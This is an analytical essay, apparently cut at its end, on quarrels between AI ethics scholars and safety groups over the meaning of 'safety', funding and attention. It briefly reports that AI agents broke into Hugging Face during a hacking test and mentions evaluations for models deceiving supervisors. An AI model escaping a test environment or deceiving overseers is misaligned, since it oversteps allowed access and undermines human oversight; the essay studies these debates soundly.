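Some critics of safety groups are certain that AI is dangerous and want stricter control of it, but they object that these groups have taken the word "safety" and changed its meaning. On 10 March 2023, twelve days before the pause letter, Gebru (2023) told her Twitter followers to read a paper about "actual safety rather than the co-opted 'AI safety' which is the opposite". Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer then at the security company Trail of Bits, wrote the paper and, when announcing it, complained about the "rampant co-opting and misuse of established terms".

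### The engineers' complaint

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, distinguishes safety from alignment. In engineering, safety means preventing a system from harming people, the environment or property, but many AI researchers use the word to mean alignment. Engineers treat a system's intended goal as only a requirement, and they start safety work by asking what harm the system could do while meeting it. Khlaaf's example is a driverless car that must get into the correct lane before a turn. Under a separate safety requirement, the car must not cross a lane boundary if that would make another road user brake, accelerate or corner at more than two metres per second squared. A car that met only the first requirement would do what its designers asked but could still cause a crash.

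A safety researcher can answer that people also value not crashing, so a properly aligned car would meet both requirements. Khlaaf responds that good intentions don't reveal hazards nobody has looked for. Somebody still has to do a risk assessment, and she thinks talk of alignment has let developers skip it.

She makes a similar point about "red teaming". In cybersecurity, a red team stages an attack to test whether an organisation can detect it and respond. In AI, the phrase has come to mean prodding a language model until it produces something harmful and then adjusting it. Khlaaf would call this stress testing. A customer who hears that a product has passed red teaming may imagine a much stricter procedure. Her employer had a commercial interest in the argument. A week after the date on her paper, the company launched a risk-assessment service for AI, which it advertised in *We need a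 new way to measure AI security* (2023).

The charge is strongest in a later paper, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), which Khlaaf wrote with Sarah Myers West after moving to the AI Now Institute. They accuse AI companies and safety organisations of "safety revisionism". Their best example is the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Regulators use safety cases to decide whether to approve a system, and they judge each case against a level of risk fixed beforehand. Khlaaf and Myers West interpret Google DeepMind's safety framework to mean that the company would also use the safety case to set the acceptable level of risk. A company that does this chooses the standard by which others will judge it, while using a term that military buyers associate with strict outside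 standards.

Khlaaf and Myers West overgeneralize when they say that "AI safety" proponents are working to speed up the military's adoption of AI. That may be true of companies that sell to armed forces, but it is hardly true of the people who signed the pause letter.

Ethics scholars have made a broader version of the complaint. The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, published "AI Safety on Whose Terms?" in *Science* in 2023. According to Lazar's *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, they argued against a narrowly technical approach and for studying AI's risks within the larger social systems the technology belongs to. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* puts their article first on its reading list and adds that safety engineers have long worked this way.

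### How system safety works

The engineers' alternative is *system safety*. Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology set it out in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a reply to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). That report is a survey of risks that 96 experts prepared for a summit in Paris. Dobbe takes his definition of system safety from Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of the discipline, who calls it "the management of hazards: their identification, evaluation, elimination, and control". A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. The system includes the machine, the people who operate it, their managers, their instructions and the law.

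Leveson mainly warns against confusing safety with reliability. Airlines use weather forecasts that are often wrong but still fly safely because pilots get fresh measurements and train for sudden changes. Facial recognition could work perfectly and still help a government persecute a minority. Dobbe concludes that a model is not safe or unsafe on its own, because whether it causes harm depends on what surrounds it.

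A fatal accident shows why an AI system's surroundings matter. On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to identify a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, but Uber expected such failures and had put an operator in the car to deal with them. The operator was looking at her phone. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, first presented at a workshop in 2020, Raji and Dobbe (2024) point out that Uber's managers could check recordings of their operators but rarely did. The accident investigators criticised the company's "inadequate safety culture". Either better software or a manager who watched the recordings might have saved the woman's life.

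### A hospital program, examined in two ways

Suppose a hospital buys a program, built on a general-purpose language model, that reads a nurse's notes on each new patient and suggests how urgently the patient needs a doctor. A system safety team would work roughly as follows:

1. Define the system and its use. The program is for adults who walk into one emergency department, and children and ambulance cases fall outside it. The system includes the nurses, the managers who decide staffing, and the patients.
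2. List the hazards. One is that a patient who needs treatment at once ends up in the slow queue. The team rates each hazard by how severe the harm would be and how likely it is.
3. Trace the causes. Perhaps the model learned from old records in which staff underrated women's chest pain. Perhaps managers cut the night shift because they were counting on the program, and the remaining nurses have no time to question it. Perhaps nobody tells the supplier when a patient in the slow queue collapses.
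4. Set constraints. Anyone with chest pain gets a heart trace within ten minutes, whatever the program suggests. The program may raise the priority a nurse has chosen but may not lower it. If the night shift falls below a fixed number, the hospital switches the program off.

The team then rates the hazards again and continues until the remaining risk is acceptable. Khlaaf gives a similar example, a skin-cancer classifier trained on too few images of darker skin. She rates the danger of missed cancers at the second-highest level for both severity and likelihood.

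Evaluators who look for dangerous capabilities would mostly ignore the hospital and study the language model. They would list abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computers or deceiving the people who supervise it. For each one, they would write test tasks, give the model tools and try hard to get its best performance. If it did well enough, its developer would have to add safeguards or hold the model back.

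These evaluators might discover that the model can find and exploit flaws in hospital software. The system safety team could easily miss this because they think of the program as something that sorts patients. But the evaluators would not learn whether the program sorts women with chest pain badly. Sorting patients badly is not a dangerous capability, and a model too weak to pass any of their tests could still do it.

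A more serious limit of the engineers' method is that it needs a defined use. Khlaaf recommends a separate assessment for each application, much as aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design and not vehicles in general. That suits the hospital much better than a public chatbot, which people use for almost anything. Khlaaf herself calls evaluating such models "intractable" as long as their uses are undefined. Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction and that simpler models would often be better where lives are at stake. A safety advocate could agree with him and still want somebody to test the general models, because companies are releasing them anyway.

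Khlaaf also admits that engineers do not yet have a good way to estimate how often a machine learning model will fail, because its designers decide how it learns but not what it learns. Many of their usual ways of checking software do not work on models either.

The break-in at Hugging Face supports both sides. It happened during a hacking test, so the evaluators were right that the ability was worth testing. But the test was also a system, with network connections, staff and alarms, and a hazard analyst would have asked beforehand how the agents might get out and who would notice. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that capability evaluators could benefit from hazard analysis.

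### Borrowing the word

AI researchers openly borrowed the word "safety" from engineers. In the early 2010s Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox proposed "safety engineering" for artificial general intelligence, as *A review on AI Safety in highly automated driving* recounts. The word became common in machine learning after Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). *A Brain-Inspired Theory of Mind Spiking Neural Network for Reducing Safety Risks* lists the five problems in that paper: harmful side effects, systems that earn their reward without doing the task as intended, supervision that takes too many resources to do often, harm done while a system is learning, and failure in unfamiliar conditions. The running example in *Concrete Problems* is a cleaning robot, which could have all five.

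Borrowing the word does not seem wrong in itself. Cybersecurity specialists took "red team" from military war games. Engineers themselves do not fully agree on terminology, and Khlaaf notes that technical standards differ in how they define "failure", "error" and "fault".

Ethics scholars have also borrowed from engineers, and Khlaaf thinks they made mistakes too. If misusing engineers' terms amounts to co-optation, both communities are guilty of it. Khlaaf criticises a 2020 framework for auditing algorithms by Deborah Raji, Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and others because it used a technique that engineers developed for hardware, whose parts break at random, whereas software fails because of faults in its design. The paper Gebru recommended therefore criticises her own work. Khlaaf also faults Raji and Dobbe for defining safety as the prevention of failures due to accidents, much as Amodei and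 his colleagues had done.

### Narrowing its meaning

A more serious complaint is that safety groups have narrowed the meaning of "safety". They might have limited it to catastrophes or to the behaviour of models, and the evidence differs for each claim.

American policy offers some evidence that "safety" has been narrowed to catastrophes. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treated discrimination and bias as safety matters. Two years later California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill about safe AI that covered only the largest models and chiefly concerned mass casualties and damage of at least $500 million. The governor vetoed it. *Contesting AI Safety*, in the online magazine Tech Policy Press, contrasts the two texts. But two documents with different authors and purposes do not establish a trend. The international report that Dobbe criticises covers bias, privacy,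 copyright and jobs, so it does not limit safety to catastrophes.

They did come close to limiting "safety" to models. Dobbe quotes their definition of a safe AI system as one with "the property of avoiding harmful outputs", and most of the remedies they discuss are technical. This tendency goes back at least to 2016, when Amodei and his colleagues defined an accident as a case where a designer had a certain aim and the system "produced harmful and unexpected results". Raji and Dobbe object that some harm is expected and consistent with the designer's wishes. For instance, companies that build facial recognition collect millions of face images because they need them. Even so, Raji and Dobbe found the existing vocabulary useful for a range of real failures and asked researchers to expand it.

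A common reply to the whole charge is that safety research already deals with ordinary failures. The best evidence is *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), a review of mostly peer-reviewed work. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two large databases for AI papers whose titles, abstracts or keywords contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", ending the search on 1 November 2023. This produced 2,666 papers, and following references from eleven influential papers added 117. They kept 383 after reading and sorted them into eight kinds of risk. The largest group concerned noise and outliers, such as a classifier that makes mistakes when its data contain errors. The second largest concerned a lack of monitoring, which includes the difficulty of seeing how a model reaches its decisions. The smallest group, undesirable behaviour, included the few papers directly about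 existential risk.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks safety research is all about extinction, but it tells us less about the groups that ethics scholars accuse. A search for "robust" brings in many researchers who may never have considered themselves part of AI safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also left out the online forums and most of the preprints, and they acknowledge both gaps.

The reply supports the engineers on the limit to models. Making the hospital's model cope better with noisy data improves its reliability, but the night shift could still be short of nurses. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh see this research as a continuation of traditional safety engineering, but much of it continues the work on reliability, which Leveson warned against mistaking for the whole of safety. They also excluded papers on a single application that offered no wider lessons. That could rule out a hazard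 analysis of one hospital program, so the review may undercount the kind of work the engineers want.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh say that public discussion of AI safety has narrowed to existential risk, even though most of the papers they read concern something else. If they are right, a fairly small group has become the public face of a much larger field. They worry that this drives away researchers and makes people who doubt forecasts of existential risk resist safety measures in general, so they propose using the word "safety" more broadly.

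*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) examines the broadest definition, which counts any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI as AI safety. A study of how deepfakes affect teenagers would qualify, even if nobody had analysed hazards or tested a model. This definition conflicts with both the usual focus on future catastrophes and the idea that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering. The engineering meaning is older, but it also leaves out research that many people would want to include.

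### Shutting others out

A group can use a word narrowly without stopping others from using it, so the charge of shutting others out needs evidence about jobs, money and influence. Some evidence comes from 2023. That year, the British government announced that its new Frontier AI Taskforce was hiring "technical AI experts", with an advisory board drawn from AI research and national security. The Edinburgh Futures Institute took this as a sign of whose knowledge the government valued. In November, *The Siren Song of AI Safety*, published by Tech Policy Press, reported on researchers who had suggested that "AI safety" was less a concept than a well-funded community that increasingly sets the terms of debate.

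Other evidence from the same period shows that ethics scholars were not simply kept out. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes a meeting at Stanford, also in November 2023, that Lazar co-organised to bring safety researchers together with people who study fairness and accountability. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation, neither known for a focus on extinction, reviewed the international report. The report said that system safety was needed, though not in its executive summary, and *Helpful, harmless, honest?* notes that this came after Raji and Dobbe had criticised the narrow focus on technical fixes. But reviewers do not usually decide what a report covers, and Dobbe complains that this one never explains how its list of risks was chosen.

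Khlaaf and Myers West think the changed meaning has also made the word easier to dismiss. They quote the American vice-president, JD Vance, who said that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" and almost immediately asked for "reliable power plants". Khlaaf and Myers West believe that talk of alignment has hidden the fact that power plants are reliable partly because engineers worry about safety. Perhaps it has, but a politician who dislikes regulation might have said the same thing about any kind of safety. The British government also replaced the word in 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

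Khlaaf and Myers West's better argument is that no public body has set a limit on acceptable risk from AI, so the companies decide for themselves how much danger other people should bear. Inviting more ethics scholars to workshops would not change this. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis, held that in a democracy technologists should measure risks and leave others to decide which are acceptable. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit equal to the risks people accept in everyday life, about 100 deaths a year per million people. Anyone could dispute that figure, and a legislature could change it. The pause letter's signatories had made much the same objection to AI companies deciding for themselves, which gives many safety advocates a reason to side with the engineers.

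## The charge that safety groups absorb money and attention

Many ethics scholars object to safety groups' money as well as to their vocabulary. The complaint usually runs together three claims that need different evidence:

- *Size.* AI safety gets more money and attention than AI ethics.
- *Displacement.* AI safety gets them at the expense of AI ethics, so present harms receive less than they otherwise would.
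- *Steering.* Donors who fear catastrophe decide, through their grants, what universities and governments study.

Safety groups may receive more money than ethics groups without having taken it from them, just as a town may spend more on roads than on libraries without having cut the library budget. A donor can also steer a university towards a topic without displacing other work, by paying for new posts and leaving the old ones alone. Displacement matters most to an offer of common cause because, if it is real, an ethics scholar who helps her new allies succeed is helping to shrink her own field.

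### Competition for attention

In June 2023, the month after the extinction statement, *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in Price 2024, *Big bang, low bar*). They compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand that draws attention away from the real issues. They added that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms attract investment and resist regulation.

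Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, urged people in May to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to focus on present problems instead. The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* presents a paper in which academic ethicists make the same complaint about industry leaders and the reporters who quote them. In October Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, said that calling hypothetical harms more important "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

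Few of these critics explain how talk of one danger would reduce concern about another. Blake Richards and three other researchers tried to in the magazine *Noema*. They argued that people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about what deserves it, so public debate tends to settle on a few topics. But they were worried about climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, which are problems outside AI. Within AI, the same mechanism could increase concern about other dangers. A reporter who starts covering AI because of the extinction story may go on to write about biased hiring software.

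Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, replies to *Nature* that in risk management, the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or about one accident per ten million flights. Price treats that rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk we should accept from a technology that could kill everyone. He thinks *Nature*'s editors could not possibly have had the expertise to be so sure that the risk from AI is below any such limit.

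This is a good reply to the word "fearmongering", but it barely addresses displacement. Under Price's rule, existential risk deserves some attention even if it is improbable. That attention may still be taken from smaller dangers, and if the rule is right, it might even justify taking it. Price accepts that time and money are finite, and he recommends that one community handle both kinds of risk because he expects this to waste less of them.

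### What headlines do to readers

The best evidence on displacement comes from two political scientists in Zurich, Hoes and Gilardi (2025). *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. Some participants read five headlines, each with the article's opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about its present dangers or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, to vary the topic but keep the tone the same.

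Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing several possible effects, how likely each effect was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. If warnings about extinction distract people, those who read them should give lower ratings to immediate risks such as bias and misinformation. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed these ratings. The adjusted P value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests.

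| Experiment | Participants | Rating of immediate risks | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 (US) | Capability, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| May 2024 | 3,000 (half US, half UK) | Impact, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| May 2024 | same | Likelihood, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| June 2024 | 4,800 (US) | Capability, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| June 2024 | same | Capability, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
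| June 2024 | same | Impact, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| June 2024 | same | Likelihood, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines raised people's estimates of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. But six of the seven changes in the table are increases, and most are too small to distinguish from zero. The one decrease, of 0.42 in May, just misses the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, and the larger experiment in June did not reproduce it. The June estimate of +0.11, with an uncorrected P value of 0.45, implies a margin of error from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as the one in May looks unlikely.

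Participants in every group also thought immediate harms from AI were more likely than existential ones, and that AI was more capable of causing them. That counts against the claim that talk of existential risk diverts a large amount of attention, at least among the public. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes stated the conclusion more cautiously than the paper's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

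However, participants using a rating scale do not have to choose between risks. They can give bias and extinction nine out of ten each, whereas an editor has one front page, a minister has limited time in parliament and a foundation has a limited budget. If an editor drops a story about a welfare algorithm to make room for one about superintelligence, readers may stay as worried about bias as before, but the families the algorithm wrongly accused lose publicity. Hoes and Gilardi could not have detected this because they chose the headlines themselves. In their first two experiments they also asked people to rank outcomes, which is closer to an editor's choice, but they base their conclusion on the ratings.

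Someone taking a course on AI safety ran a much smaller experiment, with 82 people. Participants who first answered questions about safety gave more support to policy against AI bias, with an effect of 0.23, which suggests that talk of safety might even help. This evidence is weak because the experiment compared three attitudes (how serious the problem is, whether to support policy, whether to fund research) in both directions, and only one of the six comparisons gave a significant result. If there were no real effects and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one such result would be about one in four (1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26). Participants who had just endorsed one kind of regulation may also have supported another to seem consistent.

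### Searches and laws

Late in 2023 an AI governance researcher, whose own work is closer to safety than to ethics, looked for evidence beyond surveys that attention to existential risk was displacing other concerns about AI. Part of the review used Google search data from January 2022 onwards to estimate how a rise in searches about existential risk affected searches for fourteen other subjects: four topics such as algorithmic bias, five ethics scholars and five organisations. For ten of the fourteen, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for Emily Bender tended to rise by 0.4 and those for the Algorithmic Justice League by 0.3, while searches for copyright tended to fall by 0.3 and those for "AI ethics" by 0.1.

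The review treats copyright as the only present harm that may have lost attention. But the margin of error for "AI ethics" (−0.24 to −0.02) is also entirely below zero, so this evidence supports safety advocates slightly less than the review suggests. The estimates also rest on the assumption that nothing except general interest in AI drives both kinds of search at once. The pause letter clearly did, since it cited Bender's paper and she replied within days. An event like that makes people look up Bender and existential risk in the same week, whether or not one subject takes attention from the other. The researcher accepted that the model was inaccurate and called the evidence weak.

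The evidence from government is mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, issued at the height of the alarm, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". The British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later looks more like a case of existential risk drawing attention away from present harms. Of its four round tables on risk, three dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments could deal better with present harms. That division of labour is reasonable if those bodies act, but scholars who have waited years for them to do so might not be reassured.

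Brookings, the Washington think tank, observes that policymakers moved away from existential risk at the 2025 Paris summit. It welcomes the shift because resources are limited and other risks are more urgent. Researchers could now test whether talk of extinction had been crowding out attention to present harms. If it had, laws and public money for dealing with those harms should have increased after the shift. Comparing governments' agendas before and after Paris would be more informative than another survey of readers.

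### What the funders give

The best sources on money are the funders' own announcements. The largest safety funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which spends mainly the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, written after August 2026, gives totals for technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding", which roughly means bringing people and organisations into the field.

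The largest recent pledge on the other side came from Humanity AI, a group of ten American foundations, including Ford, Mozilla and Omidyar, that promised $500 million over five years. The MacArthur Foundation, another member, lists the group's subjects as democracy, education, culture, labour and security. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) describes the first awards from the foundations' shared fund. The OpenAI Foundation, a charity that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, does not fit neatly on either side. It intends to give at least $1 billion in 2026, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026).

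| Funder | Period | Amount | What limits comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 2024 | $168 million committed | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding; excludes biosecurity |
| Coefficient Giving | 2025 | $351 million committed | Same coverage |
| Coefficient Giving | 2026 | Over $1 billion expected; $352 million in August alone | Same coverage; a forecast |
| Longview Philanthropy | 2025 | Over $60 million directed | Includes other donors' money, so totals may overlap |
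| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2026 | $20–40 million planned | Mostly, but not only, existential risk from AI |
| OpenAI Foundation (Observer) | 2026 | At least $1 billion planned | Health, jobs, communities and "AI resilience"; not a safety total |
| Humanity AI (MacArthur Foundation) | Five years from October 2025 | $500 million pledged | Much of it outside AI ethics research |
| Humanity AI, shared fund (Mellon Foundation) | May 2026 | Over $18 million | Includes $10 million for a later open call; members also make their own grants |

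Safety groups plainly do receive more philanthropic money than AI ethics groups. Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations, has pledged an average of $100 million a year for five years. One safety funder expects to commit about ten times that annual amount in 2026, and in August alone it committed 70% as much as Humanity AI's entire five-year pledge. The gap must be wider still for ethics research in the narrow sense, because Humanity AI also pays for work on journalism, libraries and the arts. AI Now and DAIR, two of the best-known institutes in AI ethics, received $500,000 each from Humanity AI's first awards. Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, is due to receive more than $70 million from Coefficient Giving over two years.

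These figures leave out public research grants, university salaries and the money companies spend on their own staff, so they do not show the full budgets of the two fields. Even one funder's figures can mislead. In a hiring notice in the spring of 2026, Coefficient Giving expected to allocate about $1 billion that year to AI safety and catastrophic biological risks together. Its later figure is about as large but covers less, so its plans for AI had grown even though the two totals look similar.

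### Fixed and growing budgets

Even a tenfold gap does not show that one field has lost money to the other. A foundation might spend $100 million a year on AI, $40 million on safety and $60 million on ethics, and then raise its safety spending by $30 million.

| | Before | After, with a fixed budget | After, with a growing budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | $100 million | $100 million | $130 million |
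| Safety | $40 million | $70 million | $70 million |
| Ethics | $60 million | $30 million | $60 million |
| Share for ethics | 60% | 30% | 46% |

If the total budget is fixed, every new dollar for safety comes from ethics. The same increase in safety funding could instead come from a growing budget, which would leave ethics with as much money as before but a smaller share of the total. Someone looking only at a chart of shares could then wrongly conclude that safety had taken money from ethics.

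We can measure displacement by comparing what ethics receives with what it would have received if safety funding had not risen:

displacement = (what ethics would have received − what it received) ÷ rise in safety funding

This is (60 − 30) ÷ 30 = 1, or complete displacement, with the fixed budget, and (60 − 60) ÷ 30 = 0, or no displacement, with the growing budget. It could also be negative if alarm about AI persuaded donors to give more to both.

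Nobody observes what ethics would have received otherwise. The calculation above assumes that its funding would have stayed at $60 million. If the foundation's trustees had originally meant to split the extra $30 million equally between ethics and safety, ethics would have received $75 million, and displacement would be (75 − 60) ÷ 30 = 0.5, even though no ethics scholar saw a grant cut.

To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need several years of budgets from foundations that support both fields, and planning papers that record where new money would otherwise have gone. Lists of rejected proposals and figures from similar foundations that never funded safety work would also help. Funders rarely publish any of this except their totals.

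Coefficient Giving's publications fit a growing budget much better than a fixed one. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, reports that its giving to all causes rose by more than 50% in 2025, to over $1 billion. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announces a large increase for global health as well, including $2 billion for work on malaria. Coefficient Giving also says that staff time, rather than money, is the main limit on its AI and biosecurity work. Its safety grants have evidently not come out of its health budget. Tuna and Moskovitz might otherwise have given some of the safety money to ethics scholars, but their record gives little reason to think so.

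The foundations that support ethics scholars have not obviously turned away from them either. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1 million over three years in 2021, and in August 2023, after the extinction statement, it gave another $1.1 million over two years. When Humanity AI began, The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2025) described its aim as reducing the power of AI's wealthy developers. If the foundations were reacting to the same AI boom that alarmed safety donors, both fields may have gained from it.

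Displacement is more plausible where both fields compete for the same limited resource, such as a government research budget or a single university post. The OpenAI Foundation may become another case. It has pledged $25 billion to health and AI resilience, and will have to decide how much of the resilience money goes to present harms. It counts safety for young users as part of AI resilience, along with model safety and biological threats.

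### Whether money steers research

Funding can also change one field without taking anything from another. *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (Gebru, 2022) is the main statement of this claim. Wired published the essay on 30 November 2022, soon after the bankruptcy of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of Sam Bankman-Fried, who had been one of effective altruism's largest donors. Besides criticising the movement's ideas, Gebru argues that "Research priorities follow the funding" and that a few billionaires who believe in an AI apocalypse provide a great deal of funding.

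Gebru describes several ways the money reaches researchers. Effective altruists pay for institutes, think tanks and research groups at elite universities. They give grants for recruiting students, and their campus groups write and teach courses on AI safety at universities such as Stanford. A safety workshop at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, offered $100,000 in best-paper prizes, with sponsorship from Bankman-Fried's charity. Gebru had not seen a sum like that in any academic discipline.

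Her most distinctive charge is that safety money pays for AI systems that harm people. OpenAI began in 2015 with promises of $1 billion from Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and others, and a mission to build AI that benefits humanity. Five years later it released GPT-3, which, she says, set off the race to build larger language models. Anthropic, which also described itself as a safety company, had raised $704 million, most of it from donors in the movement. On this account, safety money would do harm even if ethics scholars lost no funding to it.

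The charge has some merit. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation gave OpenAI's non-profit $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. But the essay treats investments in companies and grants to universities as one stream of money, even though they have different effects. A student who attends a safety course on a grant is not helping to build GPT-3. Early donors are also not solely to blame for the race, since Microsoft later put billions of dollars into OpenAI for ordinary commercial reasons.

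The evidence that safety funders try to steer research has become stronger since 2022, and much of it comes from the funders themselves. Coefficient Giving says part of its job is to help create organisations that ought to exist but don't. It gave Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal, $10 million towards an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety, and approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation. It also encourages grantees to pay higher salaries to compete for talent.

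The grant to Tsimerman is a very clear case of steering, but it could draw researchers away from mathematics rather than AI ethics. Salaries could do more harm to AI ethics. A graduate who can measure bias in a language model can probably also test it for dangerous capabilities, and if safety laboratories pay much better, some graduates will go there. Ethics would then lose people even if its funding stayed the same. Someone could check this by following the careers of recent graduates, or by comparing departments' publications before and after they received safety grants with those of similar departments that received none. Gebru's examples show that donors tried to influence universities, but not how many researchers changed subject.

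It is easier to tell whether attempts to influence governments have succeeded. Forbes India reports that Tuna and Moskovitz use grants to try to shape the work of AI companies through research, policy advocacy and even lobbying, and Coefficient Giving has recently hired someone to lead its policy work in Washington. Yet its safety grants more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, and in 2025 policymakers in Paris turned away from existential risk. The money did not keep ministers interested in that risk, though it may still have bought influence over particular laws.

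A newer worry is that the next donations depend on the stock-market listings of two AI companies, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. People who grow rich from such companies may prefer safety research that the companies find acceptable. Tuna and Moskovitz seem to have recognised this problem. In early 2025 they moved their Anthropic stake, worth an estimated $500 million that November, into a non-profit vehicle, partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". Their grantees do investigate AI companies. For example, Redwood's chief scientist helped examine the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. But the couple own no part of OpenAI, so an equally thorough investigation of Anthropic would better test their grantees' independence.

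## The charge that present harms are treated as a means

Even ethics scholars who have lost no funding to safety groups may wonder why those groups want them as allies. Critics suspect that safety advocates bring up bias, labour or surveillance because doing so attracts supporters, gives governments practice at regulating AI before more dangerous systems arrive, and answers the complaint that safety advocates care only about science fiction. On this view, safety advocates would drop these subjects once raising them stopped being useful.

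That prediction is the serious part of the charge. A scholar can work well with someone who benefits from helping her. An ally who will leave once the benefit ends is a greater risk, because by then she may have given him credibility and turned down other partners. But it is hard to prove how people would behave in other circumstances from what they say now.

### An expected-value comparison

AlgorithmWatch defines longtermism as the idea that far-future effects should "dominate decision-making" over present concerns such as building a hospital. That is a stronger claim than calling the far future a key priority, and the suspicion that present harms are treated as a means depends on it.

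Suppose an advocate who accepts it has money for only one of two projects. One is research that would lower the probability of extinction by one in a hundred million. The other is a campaign to make hospitals audit their software for bias, which would save 1,000 patients. If the campaign also won allies who helped pass a law on dangerous AI, it would lower the probability of extinction by two in a hundred million. These numbers are invented, and the table assumes that the future could hold a trillion lives.

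| | Extinction research | Audits that win allies | Audits that win no allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients saved | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fall in the probability of extinction | 1 in 100 million | 2 in 100 million | None |
| Future lives saved in expectation | 10,000 | 20,000 | 0 |
| Total with future lives | 10,000 | 21,000 | 1,000 |
| Total counting only the 8 billion people alive now | 80 | 1,160 | 1,000 |

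As long as the audits win allies, the advocate prefers them, because she estimates that they save 21,000 lives and the research saves 10,000. Once they stop winning allies, her estimate for the audits falls to 1,000 and she moves the money to the research, although the patients need the audits as much as before. The critics fear this kind of switch. If she counted only people alive now, she would choose the audits in both cases.

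Even this advocate does not see the patients purely as a means, because she counts their lives at full value. But they make up less than 5% of the campaign's total, so they rarely determine what she does. For the ethics scholar, the practical result is much the same as if she did see them purely as a means.

Many safety advocates do not reason like this, and some worry mainly about people who are already alive. In *JWS's Quick takes* (JWS, 2023), a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, David Mathers pointed out that a 1% risk of extinction amounts to 80 million deaths in expectation among 8 billion living people, though he suspects that the risk is below 0.1%. He also listed assumptions people might make to justify treating AI safety as the top priority on longtermist grounds: that the risk is not negligible, that no other extinction risk is as large and as neglected, that the future is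 astronomically valuable, and that safety work makes a significant difference. He thought none of these obvious. Someone who cares only about the living may still rank extinction above bias, but replacing a trillion lives with 8 billion cuts the weight of extinction by a factor of 125, so present harms will determine more of her choices.

Others accept limits on what they may do for the sake of the future. A contributor to *James Herbert's Quick takes* (Herbert, 2023) quotes the movement's introductory essay, which denies that effective altruism means "supporting 'ends justify the means' reasoning". The quotation doesn't show whether effective altruists follow this principle. In a discussion of *Jack Clark on the realities of AI policy*, a commenter urged readers to speak up for work on both immediate and long-term problems, but only as far as they believed in it. The commenter thought most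 longtermists saw value in at least some work on immediate problems.

### What safety advocates wrote to one another

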